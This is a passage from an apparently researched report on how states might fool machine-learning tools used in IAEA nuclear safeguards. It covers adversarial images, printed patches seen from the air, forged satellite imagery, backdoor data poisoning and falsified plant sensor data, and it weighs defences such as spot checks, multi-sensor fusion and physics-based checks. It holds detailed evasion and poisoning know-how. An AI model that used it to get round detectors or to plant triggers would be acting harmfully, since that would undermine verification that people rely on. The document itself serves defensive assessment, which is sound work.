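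The attack was also tested only on single images. A reviewer of surveillance footage sees a sequence, and an anomaly detector may respond to movement between images even if a classifier gets each one wrong. The test therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that high accuracy on unaltered images did not protect this classifier from someone who could edit its input.

### Looking for traces of editing

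Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a countermeasure that uses the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to calculate the wave patterns that make up an image. Broad waves represent gradual changes, such as shading across a wall, and fine waves represent rapid changes from one pixel to the next.

A row of pixels that all have a brightness of 0.50 contains no fine pattern. If an attacker alternately adds 0.01 to one pixel and subtracts 0.01 from the next along the row, the average brightness stays at 0.50, but the row now contains the finest possible wave, with a strength of 0.01. A person would probably not notice the change, but a program that measured the waves could detect it.

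Real photographs have edges, textures and camera noise, so their fine patterns are never exactly zero. A practical check therefore has to compare each picture with what is usual for that camera, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts as suspicious. A dark, noisy picture might cause a false alarm, and an attacker who knew about the check could look for a change that kept the usual balance of waves.

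The check can be useful without recovering the right answer. If it finds signs of editing, the IAEA can send the picture to a person, who will still see the cylinder. Evidence of tampering would itself be a serious safeguards finding.

The countermeasure would probably help much less if the operator changed the scene rather than the image files. A camera records a sticker or a tarpaulin like anything else in the room, so there may be no trace of editing to find. The countermeasure might still detect an unusual printed texture, but the Sandia demonstration concerned altered files.

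### What access to the files would give a state

To repeat the Sandia attack on a real system, a state would have to change a picture after the camera took it and before the model read it. Smartt, Anderson and colleagues note in *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* that safeguards systems include digital parts for collecting, processing, analysing, storing and transmitting data. An intruder could in principle try to interfere at any of these stages.

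Camera authentication is designed to detect this kind of interference. If it works, even a change too small to see makes the picture fail the check, because the check tests the data rather than what the picture appears to show. The state would then need to defeat the authentication, or break into the IAEA's computers and alter the picture after the agency had checked it.

An intruder who managed this might have little use for an adversarial example, because a person would still see the cylinder in it. An old picture of the empty hall could deceive both the model and the person, if the intruder also dealt with the time stamp and other records. The Sandia result is therefore a good reason not to rely on a learned model to notice tampering, but it adds fairly little to what a state with full control of the files could already do.

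### Changing the room instead of the file

A state without access to the files can still choose what to put in front of the camera. The tiny changes in the Sandia experiments would be of little use here because they depend on exact pixel values. Printing them on an object and photographing it would blur them, shift their colours and mix them with the light in the room. Researchers who make physical adversarial objects tend to use larger patterns designed to work across a range of views. People can usually see these patterns, even if they do not understand their purpose.

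Printed objects and stickers have fooled image-recognition models in experiments. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle in 2018 that Google's image-recognition service consistently classified as a rifle from different directions. Ultralytics' *Adversarial Attacks*, a page from a company that sells computer-vision software, describes an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The model misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The page also mentions a printed patch, about 40 cm square, that made a detector significantly worse at finding the person holding it.

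Distance made the printed patterns ineffective in the RAND test on a jeep. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) point out in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* that attacks can also be sensitive to an object's type, orientation, position and scale. Their title indicates that an attacker can overcome some of this sensitivity. But their white-box attack altered the input images, so it does not show that a printed object would be equally robust.

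The stop-sign figure allows a rough estimate for surveillance. Suppose a cylinder, like the cask in the earlier illustration, appears in six pictures as it crosses the view. If a disguise worked in 84.8% of pictures and failures were independent, the cylinder would escape notice in all six about 37% of the time. A state would probably consider those odds poor. The real odds could be much better or worse, because hiding a cylinder is a different task from getting a road sign misclassified, and failures in neighbouring pictures are unlikely to be independent.

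In a cylinder store, the operator would benefit from the fixed camera and the chance to rehearse, and also controls the cylinder's route and often its speed. A conspicuous pattern would still be risky, particularly on a 30B cylinder, which travels between enrichment plants and fuel factories and may be handled by people the operator does not control. Inspectors can make deception harder by bringing their own camera. Gastelum and colleagues mention a project to count containers while an inspector walks through a facility, which would produce views that the operator could not choose in advance.

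### Ordinary scenes that confuse a model

An operator may not need a special pattern to mislead a learned reviewer. While developing Limbo, Gastelum and colleagues found several failures that involved only ordinary arrangements of objects. Models trained on pictures of single containers struggled with rows of them and seemed to focus on the first one or two. Other models mistook people for containers. The researchers also suspected that some models trained on pictures of cylinders partly covered by distractor objects had learned to associate the covering object with the cylinder behind it.

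A state could more easily deny exploiting these failures than using a printed pattern, but developers can find and reduce them with ordinary testing. The Limbo team added rows, people and partly hidden containers to its images as it discovered the problems. Adding rows improved the object detectors' overall scores.

Some ways of hiding material would also defeat a human reviewer, so they are not weaknesses of the learned model. If an operator puts a cylinder inside a closed crate, neither can see it, and the IAEA has to rely on other evidence such as seals or measurements. Learned review adds a risk when a person would have recognised a cylinder partly hidden behind a cart, for example, but the model gives the picture a low score and passes over it.

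If staff regularly moved covered loads through the hall while the IAEA was collecting training footage, an anomaly detector might not flag a later diversion under a cover. Human reviewers can also get used to a routine, but they can ask why the loads are covered or request a closer look at one. The IAEA could reduce the risk by asking about unexplained routines before training on the footage.

### Testing the tool the IAEA uses

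Neither Sandia demonstration tested the IAEA's operational review software, and the experiments on turtles, road signs and vehicles were even less like such a test. No public test of a deployed IAEA tool against a deliberately staged scene appears to exist, so outsiders have no sound basis for estimating the probability that a state would succeed.

Reading the software's code would not show whether the tool can be misled. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), a Sandia paper, describes a learned component as an unknown and complex phenomenon, so evaluators have to observe what it does. A convincing trial of a surveillance review tool would take place at a cooperating facility, where a team that knew how the tool worked would try to move mock cylinders past it undetected. The evaluators should count how many whole movements the tool detects, since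 a tool that misses half the pictures of a cylinder may still catch every movement.

The team would need a fairly large number of attempts. If the tool caught all 30 movements in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a miss, and the result would still apply only to the methods the team had tried.

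Spot checks can provide some protection in the meantime. According to the RAND study of attacks on AI, the time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, and statistical alerts. If a person examined a random 1% of the pictures that the model passed over, the chance of seeing at least one of six pictures of a hidden cylinder being moved would be about 6%. At 10%, it would be about 47%. A state that needed ten such movements would face a 45% chance of exposure even if only 1% of the pictures were checked.

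These figures assume that the person recognises the cylinder on seeing it, which is less certain if the model has already marked the picture as uneventful. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, studied how model errors affect people because some error always remains. The IAEA could make its spot checks more independent by mixing flagged and unflagged pictures and hiding the model's result until the person has answered.

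## Can a site's appearance from above mislead learned image analysis?

An operator knows exactly where a surveillance camera hangs and what it can see, but doesn't choose the angle or time of a satellite image, which is also taken from much further away. In published experiments, printed patterns have hidden vehicles from learned models in images taken from a few tens of metres up, but in the most detailed experiment the effect weakened quickly with height and viewing angle. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a pattern photographed from orbit.

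A state could also mislead the analysis without changing anything at the site. It could try to get false images into the IAEA's supply, or corrupt the images used to train a model.

### Watching a known site and searching for an unknown one

Analysts monitor known sites mainly by comparing images from two dates, a method called change detection. A program can compare the images pixel by pixel or match whole objects, such as buildings. Shadows, snow and parked cars also change between images, so developers train models to ignore them and mark only changes that matter, such as a new building.

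Searching a wide area is harder because there may be no declaration or earlier finding to start from. In *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), Korda gives an example from weapons monitoring, where open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. A learned model could help by dividing a region into squares and ranking them by how much each resembles a known type of site.

A model's mistakes matter more when it searches an area too large for people to check. The IAEA's 2,800 images in 2025 amount to about eight a day, so its analysts could look at every one, regardless of a model's output. If a model instead searched 100,000 square kilometres, one square kilometre at a time, and flagged 0.1% of the squares, people would check 100 squares and never see the other 99,900. They would miss an undeclared plant if the model gave its square a low score. Parada and colleagues say that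 satellite images can reveal undeclared mining and construction, but they do not describe a learned model that searches a whole country. The greater risk may therefore come from a use that the IAEA has not yet adopted.

Change detection can also be misled. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports attacks on six models with images from three public collections. Random noise had little effect on the models' results, but calculated alterations to the pixels suppressed real changes in some cases and enlarged the areas marked as changed in others. The researchers altered the earlier image, the later image or both, and errors sometimes spread from one date to the other. The IAEA therefore needs to protect its archived images as carefully as it checks new ones. However, all these attacks required access to the image files, which an operator on the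 ground does not have.

### Patterns on the ground

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first outdoor tests of such attacks. They trained a common object detector to find cars from above, then used their full knowledge of it to calculate patterns that would lower its confidence. They placed printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from a building about 40 m up and from a drone at 60 m.

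The detector's average confidence fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. A fall hides a car only if the score drops below the detector's reporting threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still report a car whose score fell by 25%, from 0.90 to about 0.68, but not one whose score fell by 80%, from 0.90 to 0.18.

Part of the effect probably came from covering the cars. When the researchers pasted random patterns into images on a computer, confidence fell by 22% to 51%, compared with 71% to 88% for the calculated patterns. They did not print random patterns for the outdoor test, so its results do not separate the effect of the calculated patterns from the effect of covering the cars.

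*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives the same outdoor figures as Du and colleagues, so it does not count as a second outdoor test. Woo and Lee note that strips laid around a car worked best in edited images, but patterns on the roof worked better outdoors. They suggest that the strips must be placed precisely, while a roof pattern stays aligned with the car.

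Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared calculated decals with ordinary decals of the same size. They used a simulated city, where they could set the camera's position exactly, and allowed only colours that a real printer had reproduced in a test. Each decal was 2 m across and lay on a vehicle's roof. They counted an attack as successful if a model detected the vehicle in the original image but missed it with the decal added.

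The table shows how often the decal fooled a model that labels every pixel of an image, when the attacker had full knowledge of that model:

| Camera's angle from straight down | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0–10° | 28.9% |
| 10–20° | 22.6% |
| 20–30° | 17.2% |
| 30–40° | 7.4% |
| 40–50° | 4.0% |
| 50–60° | 0.9% |
| 60–70° | 0% |

Height mattered even more. When the camera pointed almost straight down, the success rate fell from 69.1% at 19–30 m to 3.6% at 50–63 m. An ordinary decal had almost no effect on this model at any height or angle.

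The decals' effect on other models varied widely. Against four object detectors, the calculated decals outperformed an ordinary one by at most 2.6 percentage points. But against another pixel-labelling model, which the researchers had not used to design the decal, a calculated decal succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary one. That model was also unusual in how many vehicles it found without any decal. A state that did not know which model the IAEA used would therefore find it hard to predict its chances of success.

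Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two toy vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulation. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, and the researchers warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors. They report that Hartnett and colleagues, who tested printed patterns in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), also concluded that the real-world threat may be lower than earlier work suggested.

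An attacker may not always need access to the model's internals. *ColorFD* (2026) proposes a physical black-box attack intended to make a detector miss objects. Its experiments use 100 existing overhead images containing 407 aircraft.

### From drones to satellites

Satellite images show less detail than the drone images in these tests. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal to be about 36 pixels wide in images where each pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, close to the sharpest that companies commonly sell, the decal would be fewer than seven pixels wide, and most of its pattern would blur away.

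A pattern about 11 m across would fit on many industrial roofs and would again be 36 pixels wide in the satellite image. Limited resolution is therefore a much better defence against patterns on vehicles than against patterns on large buildings. It is unknown whether a roof pattern would work, because the Sandia demonstration with a cooling tower altered an image file and the outdoor tests used cars.

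It is also unclear how much a state would gain from having only one building to hide. Shrestha and colleagues fooled the model in all 24 images they tried when they calculated a separate pattern for each image, but a single pattern meant to work for every vehicle and view succeeded in only 42% of them. They call the first result an upper bound because they tested each pattern on the same image they had used to calculate it. A state hiding one building would need a pattern that worked in different seasons, light and viewing angles, though not on other buildings.

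Each new satellite pass is another chance to detect a disguise. If a disguise worked 69% of the time and passes were independent, it would work ten times in a row only about 2.5% of the time. Real passes are not independent, since a pattern that fools a model on one clear morning may well fool it on the next. The IAEA could make the passes less alike by ordering images from steeper angles or at another time of day. Parada and colleagues also point out that more frequent images limit what a state can do on the ground without being detected.

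The state can also buy commercial satellite images of its own site to check how a disguise looks from orbit. This gives it better feedback than a sealed IAEA camera does, though it still does not learn how the agency's model scored the image.

Adversarial patterns may themselves be easy to detect. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, placed ten existing patterns on satellite images and trained a model to find them. The model scored 0.999, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. He then made 24 new patterns to hide vehicles in drone images. They reduced the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38, but a pattern detector scored 0.68, so the patterns were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them.

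However, the pattern detector largely missed two small black-and-white patterns, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suspected this was because they looked so different from the patterns in its training data. A pattern detector is a useful extra check, but a state could look for a pattern unlike those the detector had learned. All of Van Etten's tests used edited images, so they do not show how visible a printed pattern would be from orbit.

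Simple concealment is a strong alternative to these methods. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), which tested patterns for hiding aircraft from automated detection, notes that a pattern that must cover much of an aircraft is no better than a camouflage net. A net also hides the aircraft from people. Similarly, a state that can alter a whole roof can usually make the building look like an ordinary warehouse, as Syria is widely believed to have done to disguise a reactor. Calculated patterns make most sense when the state cannot hide an object from people but expects only a model to look at it.

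### False images in the supply

A generative model trained on real satellite images can produce a convincing picture of a place that does not exist or remove a building from a picture of a real one. Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, made such images with colleagues and told The Verge that he wanted people to question the absolute reliability of satellite imagery. According to isstracker.pl's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, he has since seen AI-made or altered satellite images circulating during events involving Iran. In the same article, Frank Backes, president of a space-industry group that shares security information, says that such fakes have not become common.

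The Iranian examples were aimed at the public. To mislead the IAEA, a state would have to get a false image into a provider's archive, pass it to the IAEA through a friendly government, or plant it in open sources. Parada and colleagues describe an older case in which a Swedish state agency edited aerial photographs to hide a government organisation's headquarters under trees and fields. The agency didn't need AI because it could alter the pictures before anyone else received them. An inspected state rarely has such control over a foreign satellite company.

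Buying satellite images from several providers makes forgery harder. If a state removed a new building from one company's image, another company's image taken two days later would still show it, as would later images from both companies. The state would have to alter all of them and keep the shadows, vehicles and tracks consistent. Other customers might also have already downloaded unaltered copies. Industry executives quoted by isstracker.pl say that the wealth of imagery makes false claims easier to debunk.

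This protection works only if someone compares the images. In 2025 the IAEA bought an average of about 15 images for each state in which it carried out verification, so it probably cannot buy a second image of every place it looks at. Two companies may also resell images from the same satellite, in which case the second purchase adds no independent evidence. If a short event appears in only one image, there may be nothing to compare it with.

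The IAEA already checks images that other governments offer. Parada and colleagues write that the checks range from comparison with safeguards data to "google searches and common sense". They also suggest training models to look for signs of manipulation. Such a model would also be learned, so a forger with a copy could keep adjusting an image until it passed.

A forged image could be especially harmful if a model were used to choose which images people see. A state could match the forgery to an older, genuine image so that a change detector would not flag it. An analyst who looked at the forgery might also be fooled, but might notice that a road now ended in an empty field.

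### Corrupted training images

Developers have few labelled images of nuclear sites, partly because the images are sensitive and partly because there are few historical cases. They may therefore train on public image collections or adapt someone else's model. Either could introduce a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular mark, called a trigger, appears in an image. The model works normally on other images, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

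An attacker might add a small mark to some pictures of factories and label them as farmland. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate the mark with farmland while still recognising factories without the mark.

Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) were the first to explore backdoors in models that classify satellite images, according to the survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). They corrupted a set of land-use images and a set of images used to judge road quality, and their backdoors posed a serious threat in both. Dräger and colleagues then developed a less visible version. They filtered the fine detail out of a trigger picture and mixed the result into the training images, so that the corrupted images looked ordinary to a person.

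A state that planted a backdoor would later have to get the trigger into an image that the model analyzes. If it could change only the ground, the trigger would have to be large enough to remain detectable despite the same losses of detail and changes of angle that affect any other pattern. An almost invisible trigger like the one Dräger and colleagues used is harder to notice in the training data, but it would be very hard to reproduce on a roof. The state would probably have to alter the satellite image as well, and if it could do that, it could remove the building from the image without needing a backdoor.

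The IAEA can weaken a backdoor without finding it first, by training the model further on a small amount of trusted, clean data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that this greatly reduced the backdoor's effect across a range of models, even when the defender did not know how the attacker had corrupted them. The experiments used general image classifiers, so the IAEA would need to repeat them on satellite images. It could use images it had bought and labelled itself.

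### Jingjie He's argument about remote sensing

Jingjie He, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that such attacks threaten the use of AI in satellite analysis for arms control and nonproliferation. In her conference abstract *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), she writes that AI could make analysts more efficient but could also make their work less accurate and less secure. She returned to the subject in *The emerging AI battlespace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, May 2026), which cites the work of Du, Adhikari, Brewer, Dräger and their colleagues.

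Besides evasion and poisoning, the abstract covers data inference, which exposes a model's training data, and model extraction, which produces a copy of the model. Data inference could show which sites the IAEA had studied most closely. An inspected state can hardly copy a model that runs on the IAEA's own computers, but if the agency bought image analysis from a commercial service, the state might be able to subscribe to the same service and practise on it.

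Jingjie He proposes six kinds of defence: quality and access controls for data and models, more robust models, better monitoring by satellite systems, better-informed staff, adaptable risk management, and plans for when something goes wrong. Only some of these concern the model itself, which seems sensible because many of the attacks depend on where images come from and who checks them.

Her concern is well founded as a warning about models, because researchers have demonstrated evasion and backdoor attacks on models that analyze overhead images. There is much less evidence that a state could use these attacks to deceive a whole monitoring system. The experiments with vehicles and edited images do not include analysts who can order another image or consult an inspector's report.

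### Radar, heat and visible light

Analysts can also make deception harder by combining different kinds of sensor. Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, thermal sensors measure the heat a surface gives off, and radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, which depend on an object's shape and material. A pattern printed on a roof changes its colours but has little effect on its shape or on the heat from the process inside. A reactor that produces 50 MW of heat, for example, still has to release it somewhere.

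Parada and colleagues add that analysts can use cooling-tower vapour and discharges into nearby water to estimate how much nuclear material a plant uses or produces. A state would usually have to change how the plant runs to hide these signs.

The argument is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested it by trying to deceive optical, thermal and radar analysis of one site at the same time. Radar models have weaknesses too. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) lists several attacks on models that recognise objects in radar images, including one that uses speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar. A state could also interfere with the radar signal or use materials that absorb it. Jingjie He's 2026 article cites reviews of such materials, as well as reports of electromagnetic interference over Crimea. However, interference is easy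 to notice and would give the IAEA a reason to look more closely.

The benefit also depends on how the IAEA combines the results. A state has to deceive all three sensors if an alarm from any one brings in an analyst, but only two if the system requires two sensors to agree. Acting on an alarm from any one sensor makes more work for analysts, however. If each sensor raised false alarms on 1% of images and the errors were independent, about 3% of image sets would produce a false alarm.

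Some violations would leave little for any of the sensors to detect. A small enrichment plant in an ordinary warehouse might release little unusual heat. The optical image would show a warehouse roof and the radar image a warehouse's shape, so a model's label of "warehouse" would match the images. The IAEA would have to find the plant another way, for example through purchasing records, environmental samples or a visit.

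## Can falsified sensor data pass as normal operation?

The flows, temperatures and weights in a plant depend on one another, so an operator who changed one instrument's readings would often make them inconsistent with the others. Machine-learning models can check for such inconsistencies across hundreds of instruments. In a large trial on a sodium test loop in the United States, they detected some crude falsifications fairly well, but the subtlest kind only slightly better than chance. The trial's scenario was an attack by an outside intruder. An inspected state would know its plant better than an intruder and would control most of the instruments.

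### Why inspectors want data they do not trust

Operators continuously record flows, tank levels, temperatures, weights and radiation readings to run their plants safely. These records could show inspectors what happened between visits without the IAEA installing anything. The agency's own systems are often extremely expensive because it has to authenticate their data, as Branney, Muhammad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Field Test of a Machine Learning Technique for Safeguards Assessment*. The cost limits how many the agency can install.

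Operator data might also reduce the need for laboratory work. The IAEA pays a considerable amount to run an on-site laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021) suggest that machine-learning models could lower the cost of nuclear material accounting by making better use of process readings, which are underused in safeguards because they are less precise than laboratory results.

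*Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards* describes a test at a Los Alamos facility where safeguards inspectors train. A model that combined several kinds of data identified what the facility was doing more accurately than was possible with any one kind alone.

However, the operator controls these instruments and their records, and could change a number in the database, interfere with a sensor, or replay data from normal operation to hide undeclared activity. The IAEA therefore has to verify operator data independently to some extent before relying on them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Data Analytics Methods for Verifying Nuclear Facility Operations* notes that the agency has few tools for doing so at large research reactors with hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators can process irradiated material. These sites are a primary route for diverting plutonium.

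### How one reading limits another

Suppose a heater warms a solution as it flows through a pipe. Three measured quantities are linked by

$$P = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $P$ is the heater's power, $\dot{m}$ is the mass of solution flowing past each second, $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature, and $c$ is a known constant for the solution. If the solution behaves like water, a 14 kW heater will warm a flow of 1,200 kg an hour by 10 °C.

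Suppose the real flow is only 1,000 kg an hour, but the operator reports 1,200. The heater warms the smaller flow by 12 °C, so the three readings no longer agree. To make them agree, the operator must also report a false temperature rise of 10 °C or a false heater power of 16.8 kW. Either change may conflict with another measurement, such as the temperature in the next tank or the building's electricity use.

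Authentication limits what the operator can falsify. If the IAEA can trust only the power reading, the operator can still falsify the flow and the temperature together. If it can trust both the power and the temperature, it can calculate the real flow from the equation and detect a false one. Small falsifications can still go undetected because of measurement error. With an error of 2% in each trusted reading, the calculated flow is uncertain by almost 3%, so a false flow reading 5% too high could easily pass as an honest error.

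The same reasoning applies to a whole plant. If the readings of 30 instruments obey 18 independent equations, twelve of the readings can vary freely and the equations determine the rest. If the IAEA authenticated twelve well-chosen instruments, or 40% of the total, the operator could construct a consistent false record only within the measurement error. With only eight authenticated, the operator could still choose four quantities freely. The choice of instruments also matters, because authenticating twelve poorly chosen ones, such as two on each of six pipes, would leave the operator free to choose six quantities.

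Engineers rarely have a complete set of equations for a real plant, so a developer can instead train a model on past records to predict each reading from the others. The difference between the predicted and actual reading, called the residual, is usually small in normal operation. An unusually large residual triggers an alarm.

A relationship that a model learns from sensor data may reflect only the operator's habits. If staff always started a pump and a heater together, the model might treat one running without the other as abnormal, even though neither physically requires the other. A harmless change of routine would then cause a false alarm. More seriously, if the data were already being falsified when training began, the model would classify that falsification as normal.

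In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Thomas Grimes, Ty Otto and Benjamin Wilson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States studied the value of partial authentication, in which only some of the operator's instruments are authenticated. Using example data from a nuclear facility, they first developed an algorithm to recognise the traces that operations of interest leave in the readings. They then used machine learning to assess how hard it would be, under partial authentication, to hide those traces by falsifying data undetected.

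Grimes, Otto and Wilson come closer to the IAEA's problem than most research on sensor attacks, because they treat the facility's own data as suspect and measure how hard concealment is, not only whether a model can spot an unusual reading. Their approach could also help the agency decide where to spend money on authentication. If securing one more flow meter made an operation much harder to hide, it might be worth more than securing ten thermometers that the operator could easily work around.

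### A trial on a sodium loop

Argonne National Laboratory, also in the United States, has a test facility that circulates hot liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors. The facility has many of the same pumps, heaters and sensors as a reactor's cooling system, but contains no nuclear material. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of detector on 30 days of the facility's records, covering 214 sensors and control settings.

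One detector looked for sudden changes in the statistics of the readings. Another predicted each sensor's next values from its recent ones. A third checked whether readings from pairs of sensors still varied together. The fourth, an autoencoder, compressed the readings into a few numbers, tried to reconstruct the readings from those numbers, and flagged a poor reconstruction as a possible anomaly.

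The researchers altered copies of the records instead of attacking the facility. This was safer, and it meant they knew exactly what the true readings were. They simulated 15 kinds of attack at five strengths, then compared each detector's scores for the altered data with its scores for unaltered data from the same period.

They reported the results as the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows the share of attacked readings a detector catches and the share of normal readings it wrongly flags at every alarm threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked reading gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one.

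For example, suppose a detector gives three normal readings scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three attacked readings scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Pairing each attacked reading with each normal one gives nine pairs. The attacked reading has the higher score in six of them, so the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. A detector that assigned scores at random would score the attacked reading higher in about half the pairs, so an AUC of 0.5 represents chance. A perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

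The table gives the AUC for six of the attacks, averaged over the detectors. The last column uses the AUC to roughly estimate the share of attacked readings that a detector would flag if it were set to flag 5% of normal readings. This estimate assumes that the scores for normal and attacked readings follow bell curves of equal width.

| Simulated attack | AUC | Attacked readings flagged (estimate) |
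|---|---|---|
| Readings that break physical relationships | 0.903 | 58% |
| Temperature spikes | 0.812 | 35% |
| Coordinated changes across several simulated sites | 0.739 | 23% |
| Replay of earlier data | 0.643 | 13% |
| Data transplanted from another facility | 0.611 | 11% |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision, with added noise | 0.592 | 9% |

Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be too high in practice. The data had one time point every 30 seconds, so a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of time points would raise 144 false alarms a day. Inspectors could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which would make the system more useful against a long falsification. But if the falsification kept exploiting the same weakness, waiting longer might not help.

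The results for coordinated attacks seem to support the idea that a false record becomes harder to maintain as it involves more instruments. Blakely and colleagues call these attacks the most detectable in their summary, although two other attacks have higher scores in their results. But the simulated coordination included blank readings and preset patterns, and the false numbers were not all calculated to agree with one another. The score of 0.739 is therefore weak evidence of how well a fully consistent false record would escape detection.

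The hardest attack to detect resembled the natural ageing of sensors. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (2025), a longer report on the trial, explains that this attack sometimes pushed the detector of sudden changes below 0.5. Genuine readings constantly fluctuate slightly. The attack removed some of this variation, so the detector rated the real data as more suspicious than the false data. A detector should therefore also flag unusually smooth readings.

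In tests by Blakely and colleagues, stronger attacks were not reliably easier to detect. They suspect that their five levels of attack strength were too similar, or that their detectors responded only once an attack crossed some threshold. The IAEA should therefore be careful about assuming that a large falsification will be detected.

These scores are only approximate. The longer report describes 12 kinds of attack and 243 runs, while the later paper describes 15 and 300, yet both give the same average score for each detector, from 0.580 for the autoencoder to 0.785 for the detector of sudden changes. The researchers also did little tuning, so they regard the scores as a lower bound on what these methods can achieve. That is fair for the attacks they simulated, but they did not design those attacks to defeat a particular detector, and an operator who did so might push the scores lower.

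Dahm and seven colleagues (2025) combined computer-network data with plant data to identify cyber events at a working research reactor. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) presents an anomaly detector designed to identify false data in several reactor signals at once. Both projects aim to protect a reactor from intruders, so the researchers could assume that the operator would provide honest training data, which the IAEA cannot assume.

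### Checks based on the physics of the process

Physical laws are a firmer basis for these checks than past behaviour because they still hold when an operator changes its routine. The Argonne team therefore also tried PRO-AID, a diagnostic program that uses equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. It can calculate quantities that no instrument measures, such as the flow in an unmonitored branch of a pipe, and compare them with readings elsewhere. It then ranks possible explanations for a mismatch, such as a faulty sensor, a sticking valve or false data.

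In one test, the researchers added 5 °C and some noise to the readings of a single thermometer near a heat exchanger. The altered temperature no longer fitted the equation for heat transfer. It was also above the level at which a nearby heater should have switched off, but the heater's record showed that it was still on.

The researchers then altered two thermometers together. This time the readings still nearly satisfied the heat-transfer equation, but the reported temperature was inconsistent with the heater's behaviour. The researchers also expected other physical relationships to reveal the problem. This shows why a system should check several relationships, but the heater revealed the attack partly because the researchers had not altered its record. An operator controls the heater and its record, and could change both.

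Blakely and colleagues say their method for detecting combined attacks assumes the attacker doesn't know every relationship between the sensors. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder but much weaker for an operator whose engineers designed or run the plant and may have a detailed simulation of it. They could use the simulation to produce a complete false record that obeys the laws of physics. The IAEA would then have to rely on at least a few measurements that the operator could not change.

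The program also tries to distinguish faults from attacks. When a sensor develops a fault, the control system responds to its wrong reading, so the rest of the record usually fits that reading. When someone alters the data afterwards, the control system has already responded to the true reading, so the rest of the record does not fit the altered data. But an operator who interfered with the sensor itself could make deception look like a fault. Inspectors should therefore treat a persistent fault in an important instrument as a reason to take their own measurement, even if the program does not classify it as an attack.

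In *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants*, Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues (2018) had already questioned checks that an attacker can also model. Using a simplified model of Iran's Bushehr reactor, they concluded that an attacker who lacked some design details could learn enough from the plant's readings to falsify data without triggering the usual consistency checks. An operator already has most of these details.

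They suggested hiding the exact definition of a check so that the attacker would not know which pattern to reproduce. This might help, but they write in their introduction that relying on secrecy eventually fails, because insiders are involved in most breaches. They expected active checks to work better. In these, the defender makes tiny random changes to commands and readings and looks for the response those changes should produce. The changes are small enough to be hidden by ordinary noise, and an attacker cannot prepare for them.

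The IAEA cannot copy this method directly because it does not control the plant. It could apply the same principle to individual instruments by testing them in ways the operator cannot predict. For example, an inspector might place a known radiation source near a monitor at an unannounced time and check whether the reading rises by the expected amount.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), from researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, proposed a related test for radiation detectors. The test exposes a detector to varied inputs and compares its response with a signature recorded before anyone could have tampered with it. It detected representative attempts to tamper with the detector's record of individual gamma rays.

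Once a detector has been in use at a site, inspectors cannot extend its original signature, because someone may already have altered the detector. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) instead compares the detector with a signature from another one. This method still detected the tampering the researchers tried, and they recommend it as a fallback. The comparison detector has to be trustworthy, so the IAEA would need to keep it out of the operator's reach.

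A physics-based check can become weaker when a faster learned model replaces its equations. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* that small, physically plausible changes to a few inputs could make learned models of a simulated heat exchanger give badly wrong predictions without triggering standard checks.

### High scores on honest data

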